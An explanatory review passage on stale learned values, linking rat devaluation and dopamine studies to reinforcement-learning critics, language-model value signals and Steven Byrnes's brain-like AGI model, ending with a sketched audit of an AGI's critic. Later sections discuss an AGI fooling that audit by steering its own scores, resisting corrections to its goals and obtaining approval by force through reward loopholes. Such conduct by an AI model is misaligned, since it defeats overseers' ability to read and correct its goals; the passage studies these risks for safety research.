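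| Papageorgiou and colleagues | Dopamine in the accumbens | Rats ate their fill of one reward | An hour of eating before the test | Old ranking at the first cue, new ranking soon after |
| Mamaligas and colleagues | Midbrain dopamine cells | Hunger or thirst | Yes, during the tests | New worth |
| Sadacca and colleagues | Midbrain dopamine cells | A later sound began to bring reward | Reward after B, never after A | New worth |
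| Daw and colleagues | Blood oxygen in the ventral striatum | Chances of winning drifted | Yes, throughout the task | Mixture |
| Eder and colleagues | Blood oxygen in several regions | Announcement | None | Probably new worth |

The two salt experiments conflict most directly. One difference is where the experimenters recorded. Activity in the ventral pallidum may reflect a new need at once, while the dopamine response to a cue still depends on past experience. Recording both signals in the same rats on the first day of their first salt shortage would test this.

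The Fos results from Robinson and Berridge complicate that explanation, because the salt lever increased activity in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine cells, before the rats had tasted salt in their new state. But Fos builds up slowly, and the rats were also approaching and nibbling the lever. The area also contains other kinds of cells. Sadacca and colleagues recorded 632 cells there during training and a later reminder session, and classified fewer than half as likely dopamine cells. So the Fos increase doesn't establish that dopamine cells responded to the lever as a cue.

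The dopamine recordings also seem inconsistent, since cells responded to a sound that had never come before reward but not to a salt cue when rats first needed salt. The rats in the sound experiment already knew the reward was good and only had to infer that the sound led to it. The salt-starved rats knew what the cue predicted but had only experienced that outcome as unpleasant. The thirsty rats had the same difficulty with sugar water. Dopamine responses to cues may likewise reflect inferences about what leads to what but still rely on an outcome's past value.

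Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine responds only to value. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* cites recordings in which rats' dopamine cells responded when a reward's sensory features changed but its value didn't. Papageorgiou and colleagues occasionally gave rats the wrong reward. Once the rats were sated on one reward, dopamine release increased only when the unexpected reward was the one they still wanted. They note that these swaps were rare and brief, whereas reward changes in other tasks last longer and matter more to the animal. A burst of dopamine could therefore reflect an unexpected flavor in one task and a better reward in another.

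None of these signals can safely be treated as a pure cache. The closest is the dopamine response to a cue in a bodily state the animal has never experienced, which can reflect the outcome's old value until the animal learns the new one. If a signal stays the same after a successful devaluation, it is probably out of date at that recording site and time, though another signal in the same brain may have changed. If the signal does change, the subject may have planned, replayed past events, used a stored prediction of the outcome, or looked up a value it had previously learned in the same state. Recording the first response in an unfamiliar state, before the subject experiences the outcome again, rules out only the last of these explanations.

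## Critics in artificial agents that disagree with what the agent does

Neuroscientists have to infer which brain signal, if any, carries a stored value. Many artificial agents output the critic's estimate separately, so researchers can read it exactly at every step and compare it with what the agent does.

### A wall, a coin and a move to the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of this kind. They trained neural-network agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level,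 generally ignoring the coin.

Each agent had an actor and a critic. To find out what the critic had learned, the experimenters recorded its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference.

They then let the character pass through the end wall. The actor kept going right all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor that shared the critic's preference would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall and fell once the character had gone through. The designers had rewarded the coin, but the critic's values were highest at the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

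The actor and critic could disagree because this kind of agent needs its critic only for training. An action that turns out better than the critic's estimate becomes more likely, but the actor doesn't consult the critic when it chooses. In training, every step to the right also brought the character closer to the wall, so the actor never experienced one without the other. Suppose the critic values the wall at 9 and the spot just beyond it at 6. With a discount of 0.9, stepping through gives an error of 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6. That error would have made the step less likely during training, but it had no effect in the test because learning was off.

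The wall's high value resembles an out-of-date value because it summarized past levels well but doesn't fit the current ones. But this agent has no world model or separate record of its goal, so nothing inside it implies a different value. The value is mismatched with the reward its designers chose.

Later work mostly varied the training. Langosco and colleagues had already found that agents pursued the coin much more often if 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information. These results concern behavior, and an actor can improve without its critic learning to assign value to the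 coin.

### Values that change while the weights stay fixed

A critic trained by a model-free method can also keep up with changes almost immediately. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, showed this with a recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds back into the next. At every step their network received what it could see, its last action and its last reward, and it produced an action and a value estimate. The estimate has the form

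V = f(o, h; w)

where o is the current observation, h is the network's activity, which carries traces of recent events, and w stands for the weights, the strengths of its connections.

A model-free rule used prediction errors to slowly adjust the weights w over a long series of related tasks. The experimenters then fixed w and gave the network new tasks. In one, it had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of reward. It tried both and gradually settled on the better one. Since w could no longer change, all of this learning took place in h.

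*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) calls this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning procedure produces another. It lists three ingredients: a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, a set of interrelated tasks, and inputs that include the last action and reward.

The two kinds of learning respond differently to a reversal. Suppose a target on the left has been giving a reward of 1 and a target on the right nothing, and then they swap. After one unrewarded trial on the left, a simple critic with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its value for the left from 1 to 0.9 and leaves its value for the right at 0. A recurrent network trained on many such reversals can treat the missing reward as evidence that the sides have swapped, so its value for the right can rise before the right has given any reward. Wang and colleagues trained their network on a similar task and found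 that its prediction errors changed for both targets after experience with only one. Dopamine cells in monkeys had already shown the same effect.

The weights in these simulations had a learning rate of 0.00005, at which a simple critic would need nearly 14,000 updates to halve an outdated value. Learning in the network's activity was orders of magnitude faster. In the two-step task, the same kind of network behaved like a planner, although its training had been model-free. "Model-free" here describes how the weights changed during training, and a network trained that way may not need further weight changes to revise its values.

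In another simulation, the same team gave the network the rewards as an input. The network moved among 32 positions whose links never changed, but each episode used a new assignment of rewards to positions, out of more than a billion possible. The network had five steps to process the rewards before it could move, and over those steps its value estimates moved closer to the reward ahead. On assignments it had never seen, it scored close to the best possible and better than an agent with a successor representation.

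This comes close to a revaluation test of a critic, and the critic passed. But throughout the network's training, the rewards changed while the links between positions stayed fixed, so there is no reason to expect its values to adjust equally well if one position began to lead somewhere new.

Brains may divide learning in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment on reversals in which learning across sessions depended on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on activity there.

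Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also learn with fixed weights by using the history in their input. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out that when the weights are fixed, any change in a value estimate must come from the new context. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this dependence in its definition of value, writing V(s, C) instead of V(s), where C is the context.

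Such a system isn't always clearly model-free or model-based. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behavior and found that its strategy fitted neither description. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to choose. In principle, a result stored before a change could be out of date when the network retrieves it, so fixed weights and a flexible context don't rule out caching.

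### A default policy that ignores the goal

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent in which part of the network falls behind the goal even though the goal is among its inputs. The agent has two recurrent networks with the same inputs. One learns a simple default policy, and the other learns a fuller policy that decides what the agent actually does. Training maximizes

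expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

where λ (lambda) sets how much simplicity counts.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one was the goal more often. The default network learned to ignore the cue. The intact agent still reached the rarer goal when cued, because the fuller policy overrode the default. When the experimenters disabled the fuller policy, the agent went to the more frequent goal regardless of the cue.

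The same objective makes well-practiced actions harder to drop. The penalty for departing from the default is

Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π(a) is the fuller policy's probability of action a and π₀(a) is the default's. Suppose a lever stops being worth pressing and the fuller policy should now press only 10 percent of the time. After brief training the default might press 50 percent of the time, and the penalty is 0.37. After long training it might press 95 percent of the time, and the penalty is 2.38, more than six times as much. In the simulations, agents with longer training were slower to stop pressing after contingency degradation, and disabling the default reduced this effect.

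A default policy outputs action probabilities, not values, so it can keep an agent pursuing an old goal without containing an outdated value that an observer could find. Habits work in much the same way in Miller and colleagues' account. The model in *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) is designed so that only its goal-directed part receives the goal as an input, a separation that Moskovitz and colleagues' agent learned.

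### Cutting a reward after training

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest equivalent of outcome devaluation for artificial agents, a test modeled on experiments with animals and people. An agent learns to move around an area with two endpoints, T1, which gives a reward of 4, and T2, which gives a reward of 2. The experimenters then cut T1's reward to 1 and start the agent close to T1, in a zone it can't leave, so that it experiences the reduced reward and nothing else. Finally, they start it near the middle of the area and see which way it goes.

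With their discount of 0.97, 23 steps of delay roughly halve a reward. T1 is therefore the better choice before the cut, and T2 after it, unless the better target is at least 23 steps farther away than the other. On a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, the best choice should switch from T1 to T2 on almost every square.

The experimenters scored each agent by its regret, the sum of the training steps it still needed, weighted by how often it failed to reach T2.

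| Agent | How it uses the news about T1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Updates one stored value at a time | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | Passes each error back over many earlier steps | 14,920 |
| Limited planner | Has a world model, but updates only the value of its current position | 1,720 |
| Full planner | Recalculates every value from its world model | 0 |

With a learning rate one-tenth as high, Sarsa(λ)'s regret rose to 134,820. The full planner's regret stayed at 0 because, even with slower learning, its model had time to become accurate before the test.

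A world model was not enough to make larger systems adapt. MuZero, a program that learns a model and plans with it, did not adapt effectively. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, then tested two others, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets. They switched learning off during each evaluation, just as extinction tests are meant to prevent new learning. Neither system adapted while its new experience was confined to the area around target T1.

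One cause was replay. In DYNA, replay repairs stale values, but DreamerV2 learned from a store of past experience that included the rewards as they were at the time. If a fraction p of the stored arrivals at T1 date from before the cut, their average reward is

4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

This is more than T2's reward of 2 when p is above one-third. DreamerV2's world model did overestimate T1. When the experimenters emptied the store, the model learned T1's new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

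Wan and colleagues identified two other causes in simpler agents. Some agents, like the limited planner in the table, updated values only for the places they were visiting. Others predicted two steps ahead assuming they would keep acting as before, which is also a weakness of the successor representation. These agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. The model-free agent did better by continuing to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

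Later versions overcame much of this problem. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a DreamerV2 agent that adapted when it deleted old experience only near places it had revisited. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapted when separate models covered different parts of the environment.

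Outcome devaluation tests of artificial agents score the agent's choices and sometimes check the rewards its world model predicts. No published experiment appears to have trained a deep network on a fixed reward, devalued that reward, and then compared the critic's estimates with the agent's choices. Langosco and colleagues made the same comparison after moving a coin that the agent had been rewarded for reaching, so a method for doing this exists.

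### Value estimates and old goals in language models

A language model usually has no critic when people use it, but its internal activity can contain something similar. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used TD learning to train a small network to predict from a model's activity whether its answer would be correct. Even before the model had begun to answer, the network could predict this about as well from fewer than 1 percent of the units in a layer as from all of them.

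The experimenters then set the top 1 percent of these units to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across four layers. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units left accuracy at 74.6 percent. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the top units may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

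The units predict success by a benchmark's standard, which did not change. To test a changed goal, researchers could instruct the model to give wrong answers and check whether the signal then tracked wrong answers or still tracked correct ones. Without such a test, the signal could be either an estimate of success at the current task or a fixed association with correct answers.

Behavioral tests show that a goal stated in a model's instructions doesn't always fully control its behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moved around a grid toward a stated goal. It picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs, and in 67.3 percent when one of two paths contained the key. The paper conjectures that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw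 something similar in an agent that earned reward only for opening chests. It had trained with few keys and many chests, and when keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests.

An agent's recent behavior can also lead it away from its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings to see whether the agent would keep producing nonsense or return to its assigned goal. The results suggested that agents drift from a goal mainly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, and less because the instructions are far back in the text.

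*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a full devaluation experiment for a language-model agent. The experimenter would train two identical copies of the agent, one briefly and one for longer, by rewarding particular responses to cues. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by announcing the change or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. The test would give no feedback.

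A devaluation test on a language model needs a control that a test on rats doesn't, because the model has read about habits and might imitate a habitual subject. A copy that hasn't had the training would read a description of it and take the same test. If the copy also kept responding for the worthless outcome, training would not be needed to explain the result. Where the agent's habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart, the experimenter would also disable the path from cue to response and check whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome again. Recording the critic's value estimates during the same test would allow the missing comparison between the critic and the agent's behavior.

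### When a network's values go out of date

A change in goal or bodily state can immediately change a critic's value estimate only if the critic's input includes information about that change. A critic whose only input is the sight of a lever will assign the lever the same value whether the agent is hungry or full.

A critic's values can still be wrong when it receives the relevant information, if that information never varied in training. Suppose a critic values a lever at a + b × g, where g is 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 when it is full, and the correct value when hungry is 0.9. If the agent is always hungry in training, any a and b that add up to 0.9 will fit. A critic that starts with both at 0 and adjusts them equally will reach 0.45 for each. The first time the agent is full, the critic will value the lever at 0.45, although food is now worth nothing. Training in both states would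 leave only one solution, a = 0 and b = 0.9. The CoinRun critic had the same problem, since the coin was on the screen but had never appeared away from the wall in training.

If a critic's inputs and training don't cover a change, its weights must change to correct the old value. That value can last indefinitely in an agent with fixed weights. If the agent keeps learning, the value lasts until new experience or replay updates it, though DreamerV2 shows that replay can also preserve it.

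| Network | Did it receive information about the change? | Did training include such changes? | Did weights update after the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun critic | Yes, on the screen | No | No | High value for the wall |
| DreamerV2's reward model | Only by experiencing the new reward | No | Yes, from a mix of old and new experience | T1 overrated |
| Wang and colleagues' network, with rewards as input | Yes | Yes | No | Values follow the new rewards |
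| Moskovitz and colleagues' default policy | Yes | Yes, but the penalty on complexity favored ignoring the cue | No | Heads for the usual goal |

The same network can adapt to some changes and not to others. Wang and colleagues' network could revalue any of its 32 positions within a few steps, but what it had learned about how the positions were linked was stored in its weights, which no longer changed.

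## Reading what a brain-like AGI wants from its learned values

The artificial critics in the previous section score a frame of a game or a position on a grid. In Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, the critic scores thoughts, so its output depends on what the animal is thinking about as well as what it sees. To predict what a brain-like AGI will pursue, an observer would therefore need to know which thought each score belongs to.

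### From a thought to an action

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. According to *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), more than 90 percent of the brain belongs to the Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch during the animal's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It runs on rules that evolution fixed, and it regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and many reflexes.

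A decision begins when the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex and contains the world model, produces a thought. The thought can combine what the animal sees, is about to do and expects to happen. Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum, take this thought as input. One of them, the critic, predicts the thought's valence. Perhaps hundreds of others predict bodily reactions such as salivation, nausea or goosebumps.

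The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information about the body, such as a shortage of salt, and returns the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the animal keeps the thought and carries out any action it contains. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and, according to the introduction to Byrnes's valence series, looks for another one partly at random. The Thought Assessors learn by comparing their predictions with what the Steering Subsystem did.

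The model therefore has two valence signals, the critic's prediction and the actual valence. The Steering Subsystem often uses the prediction unchanged as the actual valence, but its own rules can override it, for instance when the animal is in pain. A readout of the critic alone would not show these overrides.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk says the theory's details are far from validated, but cites some support for it. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed rules there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center. This evidence is consistent with a brain in which many fixed signals train a general learner, but it doesn't test whether a critic scores thoughts. The essay's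 writer is also not a neutral judge, having proposed a related theory in 2016.

### Two pathways to a new value

In *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes uses the model to explain why salt-starved rats were drawn to a salt cue at once, while thirsty rats had to learn what sugar water was worth to them. A change in bodily state can alter a thought's actual valence through two pathways.

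One route is through the critic. Feelings of thirst are part of a thirsty rat's thoughts, so the critic can learn that drinking sugar water while thirsty is good, but only if the rat has done it. Later, the rat's world model learns that a lever brings sugar water. When the thirsty rat next thinks of pressing the lever and drinking, the critic predicts a high valence, the Steering Subsystem adopts the prediction, and the rat presses the lever.

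The other pathway leaves the predictions unchanged. The salt cue makes a Thought Assessor predict the taste of salt, whether or not the rat needs any. A fixed rule in the Steering Subsystem returns a positive valence for that prediction when the body is short of salt. The critic may still predict something unpleasant, because salt has been unpleasant every time so far.

The thirsty rats had all the information they needed, but in separate places. Their Steering Subsystem had an innate rule that drinking is good when thirsty, and their world model predicted a drink after the lever press. The bodily prediction of drinking should have connected the two, but it was too weak at the lever.

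Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily responses extend back only seconds or a few steps from the event, while predicted valence extends back much further. Suppose someone's crush has agreed to go on a date with them once they find a proper job. Two months later, they are spell-checking a cover letter. This dull task has gained some appeal from the romance, or they wouldn't be doing it, but clicking the spell-check button doesn't make their heart race. Byrnes links the difference to the size of the predictors. In rodents, the valence predictor may take up about 20 percent of the extended striatum (the striatum plus some related areas), while each bodily predictor takes up a tiny fraction of a percent.

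A reader of the post commented that "fading" could mean several things. A bodily predictor may learn slowly about early steps, or it may never learn to respond to them strongly. It may also be too small to recognize anything except an obvious sign that the outcome is coming. An experimenter could distinguish slow learning from the other two possibilities by training the predictor for longer.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that the original account was too simple, at least for people. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, even the distant idea of eating one would probably have made him nauseous, so some bodily predictions seem to extend further than the rule allows. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several nausea predictors with different sensitivities, some of which may train others. Byrnes has also deprecated a 2020 post on the salt-starved rats that contains many mistakes, and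 directs readers to the 2024 account instead.

### How practice moves valence to the action

Byrnes gives the example of walking to a shelf to get candy. Walking has no particular appeal, but the thought "I'm walking over to get the candy" has a positive valence because it includes the candy. With enough repetition, TD learning moves the valence from the candy back to the walking. The thought of walking to the shelf then has a positive valence by itself, and a person may set off without thinking of candy.

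On this account, a habit can form without any loss of knowledge. The world model still links the shelf to the candy, but the thought that starts the action no longer includes that link. This fits Bouton's evidence that overtrained rats can become sensitive to devaluation again in a new box.

Byrnes therefore objects to calling habits model-free. The thought of biting one's nails and the thought of going to a shop for candy are both states of the world model, and a person acts on either if its valence is positive. They differ in whether they include a consequence. Byrnes also objects that "model-based" covers two unrelated things: the cortex's learned predictions, and innate rules such as the one for salt, which predict nothing.

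The objection to the term "model-free" is partly about wording, since experimenters would get the same results whatever they called the habit. But it also changes what an observer should do, because if one critic scores thoughts of an action both with and without its consequence, the observer can give it both versions and compare the scores.

Byrnes's explanation is still a version of the cached-value theory, because the practiced action carries a learned valence. It therefore has the same difficulty explaining why overtrained rats kept pressing on an omission schedule. A habit with no value attached would not show up in any score.

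Byrnes calls devaluation experiments "annoyingly indirect" evidence about the brain. He can usually list several explanations for why monkeys did or didn't respond to devaluation with two brain areas switched off. He prefers evidence about which neurons connect to which, what happens when experimenters stimulate or destroy them, and how brain regions evolved and develop. Inferring an AGI's goals from a rat's lever pressing is even more indirect, because it also assumes that the AGI resembles the brain in the relevant way.

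### Proposals for reading values

The Asterisk essay argues that any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple steering subsystem, and would also need something like Thought Assessors to act on learned concepts. An AGI built this way would have value signals that people could read. The essay acknowledges that if general AI comes from large language models instead, Byrnes's model may not be very useful for understanding its safety.

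Byrnes sees these signals as an easier substitute for full interpretability, meaning an understanding of what a learned network does and why. Programmers could choose what each Thought Assessor predicts, such as whether a plan will break a human norm. They could also split the valence prediction by innate drive, with separate numbers for how much of a plan's appeal came from curiosity and how much from a drive to help. They could do this without understanding the plan, but they would get answers only to questions they had thought to build in.

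If bodily predictions in an AGI weaken the further away an event is, as they do in rats, a predictor of norm-breaking might respond only just before the AGI broke the norm. A plan whose harmful step was weeks away could then be scored as safe. This is an inference from rats, and it may not hold if engineers give such predictors more capacity than a rat's brain does.

A score for a single concept is harder to interpret than a score for a plan. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that a concept's valence is a learned rule of thumb that plans will seem better or worse the more they resemble or involve the concept, not a judgment about any particular plan. Someone who dislikes mosquitoes may love a plan to get rid of them, even though the plan involves mosquitoes.

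The same plan can also score differently depending on how the agent thinks about it. Byrnes compares "I will go to the gym, thus following through on my New Year's Resolution" with going to the "loud and cold and smelly gym." As a simple model, he treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with more weight on the parts the agent is attending to. If the agent keeps thinking, it has further thoughts, each with its own quick score, and it can change its mind.

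Other proposals would set values instead of reading them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests finding a concept such as corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept human correction, in an AI's world model and making that concept the AI's goal. Byrnes supports research on setting the valence of chosen concepts by hand, but sees several unsolved problems. An AGI may not have learned the right concept yet, and a concept it has learned may change as it learns more. If the concept changes, a value fixed by hand could go out of date.

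*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* warns against relying on interpretability alone. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of learned rules that nobody could easily put into words, and an AGI might have many more. Even if experts could understand any one entry in its world model after careful study, they would have millions to study.

### A water sample nobody will test

Suppose a brain-like AGI runs a plant nursery through a robot body. Every morning for two years it has walked to a well and collected a water sample, which a laboratory tested for contamination. The nursery now uses mains water. The laboratory has told the AGI that it will throw away any further samples, and the AGI understands this.

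While the tests were useful, a completed sample had a valence of 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.01 per trip, two years of practice have raised the valence of walking to the well from 0 to almost exactly 0.8. An hour spent on a useless sample has a valence of −0.6. Using Byrnes's weighted average, the valence of the whole thought is

(1 − w) × 0.8 + w × (−0.6)

where w is the weight on the consequence. The result becomes negative when w is above 0.57, so the AGI could think of the useless sample in passing and still set off.

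The table gives the critic's scores for this and two other actions. In the thoughts that include a consequence, the consequence has a weight of 0.7 for the well and 0.5 for the alarm. All the numbers are invented.

| Thought | Critic's score |
|---|---|
| Walk to the well | 0.8 |
| Walk to the well for a sample nobody will test | −0.18 |
| Plug into the pump-house charger | −0.7 |
| Silence the frost alarm | −0.2 |
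| Silence the frost alarm so that an urgent repair can continue | 0.4 |

An observer could misread these scores in four ways. All four are inferences from the experiments on animals and people, combined with Byrnes's model, because no brain-like AGI exists to observe.

A score of 0.8 for walking to the well helps an observer predict what the AGI may do when it is busy, but not what it would choose on reflection. The observer may wrongly conclude that the AGI is determined to go there, when it would stay at the nursery if it had time to consider the consequence. The driver who has just moved house would also choose differently with time to think, as do practiced people who press an old key only when hurried.

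The pump-house charger has the opposite problem, because its score is low but the AGI will seek it once its internal state changes. The charger's strong current sets off an alarm in the robot that the Steering Subsystem treats as bad, so the critic has learned a score of −0.7. The robot normally charges elsewhere and has never run low. Its designers wrote a rule that makes a prediction of imminent charging attractive when the battery falls below 10 percent. During the first long power cut, the robot comes near the pump house with 8 percent left, and the rule makes the charger attractive, but the critic may still predict −0.7.

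This error closely resembles the case of the salt-starved rats. Earlier readings from the critic would not have revealed it, however many were taken, but an observer could have worked it out from the designers' rule. Byrnes also points out that programmers could change how an AGI's drives count toward valence, which would immediately alter even its long-term plans. A score taken before such a change may be a poor guide to what the AGI wants afterward.

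In the frost alarm example, an observer who checks each action without its consequence finds a score of −0.2 for silencing the alarm and concludes that the AGI is unlikely to do it. The AGI silences the alarm anyway because it is thinking of the repair, which has a valence of 1. Actions that an agent takes only as a means to an end will often look neutral or unpleasant by themselves, like walking to the shelf for candy. This may be the most serious of the errors for safety, because a harmful step in a plan could pass inspection if the inspector doesn't consider what the step is for.

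An observer can also use a score to predict the AGI's next act correctly and still be wrong about its goal. Suppose the AGI is busy one morning and walks to the well, as the 0.8 suggested. It might want the water tested, but it might equally be acting out of habit or enjoying a route that passes the greenhouse. Similarly, salt-starved rats pressed more even when the lever had never earned salt. Counting correct predictions would make the observer more confident without showing why the AGI went. To find out whether the AGI cares about safe water, the observer could tell it that the nursery now gets its water from a river and see whether it goes there to take samples.

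### An audit modeled on the extinction test

Observers could give an AGI a devaluation test in extinction while recording its critic. This is only a sketch of an audit, and nobody has run it.

1. Choose the practiced task and a control task with as much practice, such as carrying seed trays. Record the scores for both.
2. Change the goal behind the practiced task without letting the AGI perform the task again. In the example, the laboratory announces that it will throw the samples away.
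3. Confirm the change. The world model should predict that nobody will test the next sample, and the AGI should prefer a small benefit to another completed sample when offered the choice.
4. Freeze learning, including any offline replay. Restart the AGI from the same saved state before each reading, because a network can revise its values through its activity even when its weights are fixed.
5. Read the critic's score and the actual valence for the action alone, then for the action with its consequence. Each time, check which concepts are active in the world model.
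6. Let copies of the AGI choose in a simulation, some with time to think and some without.

Some people still wanted their snacks after a filling meal, so researchers need to confirm that an outcome has lost its value before they call a learned value out of date. If the AGI hopes that another laboratory will test the sample, its high score isn't out of date.

The main measure is the gap between the two scores:

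gap = score for the action alone − score for the action with its consequence

For the well, the gap is 0.8 − (−0.18) = 0.98. The control task is necessary because adding any detail to a thought can change its score, as in the gym example. If carrying the trays scores 0.8 alone and 0.7 with its consequence, which is still useful, about 0.1 of the gap for the well may be unrelated to the laboratory's announcement.

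| Action alone | Action with its consequence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The action has a stale value, which the AGI would override if it considered the consequence |
| High | High | The AGI has another reason to act, or its value for the outcome is out of date |
| Low | High | The AGI would take the action as a means to the consequence |
| Low | Low, but the AGI acts anyway | An innate rule or a value-free habit may control the action |

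If both scores are high, a further test is needed, because the AGI, like the thirsty rats, may know what its action leads to but have the wrong value for that outcome in its present state. The observers could turn learning back on in one copy, let it experience the outcome once or a few times without performing the action, and read both scores again. If the score with the consequence then falls, the value of the outcome was out of date.

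The observers should also repeat the readings in simulated internal states, especially ones the AGI has never been in. In the nursery, they would set the battery reading to 8 percent and present the charger at close range. The first reading matters most, because the AGI may have learned from the new state by the time of later readings. The observers would need to read the actual valence, since the critic's score might not have changed.

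The hardest step is probably checking which thought is active. Asking an AGI to think about the well doesn't guarantee that it thinks only about the well, and it may be considering a consequence the observers don't know about. Byrnes identifies a related difficulty in training Thought Assessors on labeled videos. A signal that learns to detect one person deceiving another may not respond to the AGI's own intention to deceive. Likewise, a signal for "someone collects a sample" may not respond to "I'm going to collect a sample."

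An AGI that recognized the audit might also influence the result. Byrnes notes that many people can cry on demand by thinking of something that makes the brain predict crying. An AGI could perhaps lower a plan's score in a similar way, by dwelling on the plan's unpleasant parts while observers read the score. Comparing the scores with the AGI's choices in a simulation would help, unless the AGI recognized the simulation too.

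### Whether continued learning solves the problem

A brain-like AGI would keep learning while it worked, and this would soon correct its stale values for frequent actions with clearly bad results. Suppose the robot keeps going to the well and each trip gives the critic a target of −0.6. At a learning rate of 0.01, the score for walking there becomes negative after 85 trips, or about three months. At a rate of 0.1, it takes nine trips.

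But the laboratory's announcement may not be enough for the critic to learn from. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, yet finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Reading about the drug has changed Byrnes's world model but has had little effect on the Thought Assessors, which learn mainly from felt experience. Similarly, the nursery AGI could correctly explain why the samples are useless while its critic still scored the walk at 0.8.

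Even making the trips might not correct the score. When the Steering Subsystem adopts the critic's prediction as the actual valence, the critic gets no independent sign that the prediction was wrong. The robot fills a bottle at the well and walks home as before, and it may encounter nothing that an innate rule would treat as bad. The critic can still learn from a later thought with a lower valence, such as the thought of the sample in the laboratory's bin, but only if the AGI has that thought while the critic can link it to the trip.

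Learning also can't correct a wrongly low score if that score keeps the AGI from ever trying the action. And if an action is irreversible, learning corrects its score only after the damage is done.

When a correction does arrive, the critic may apply it to the wrong thing. *The technical alignment problem* lists bad credit assignment as an obstacle to giving an AGI the intended goals, along with the AGI manipulating itself or its training. In Byrnes's model, the thought active when the training signal arrives usually gets the credit or blame. A robot that was thinking about the rain when it learned of the wasted sample might come to dislike rain and still like the well. An AGI that valued its present goals might also try to prevent corrections that would change them.

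A more basic problem is that learning fits values to reward, and the reward may not match what the designers intended. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that continued learning tends to produce an AGI whose motivations fit its reward function too well, including the function's errors and loopholes. For instance, if human approval is part of the reward, the AGI may learn to get it by force. A value learned before the AGI discovered this loophole could then be closer to what the designers wanted than an up-to-date one.

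Continued learning also makes audit results go out of date. A reading of the walk's value would still be roughly right a week later at a learning rate of 0.01, but could be badly wrong within days at 0.1. Observers would have to pause a fast-learning AGI often to repeat the readings, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* points out that a developer who keeps doing this may lose out to a less careful competitor who lets its AGI run.
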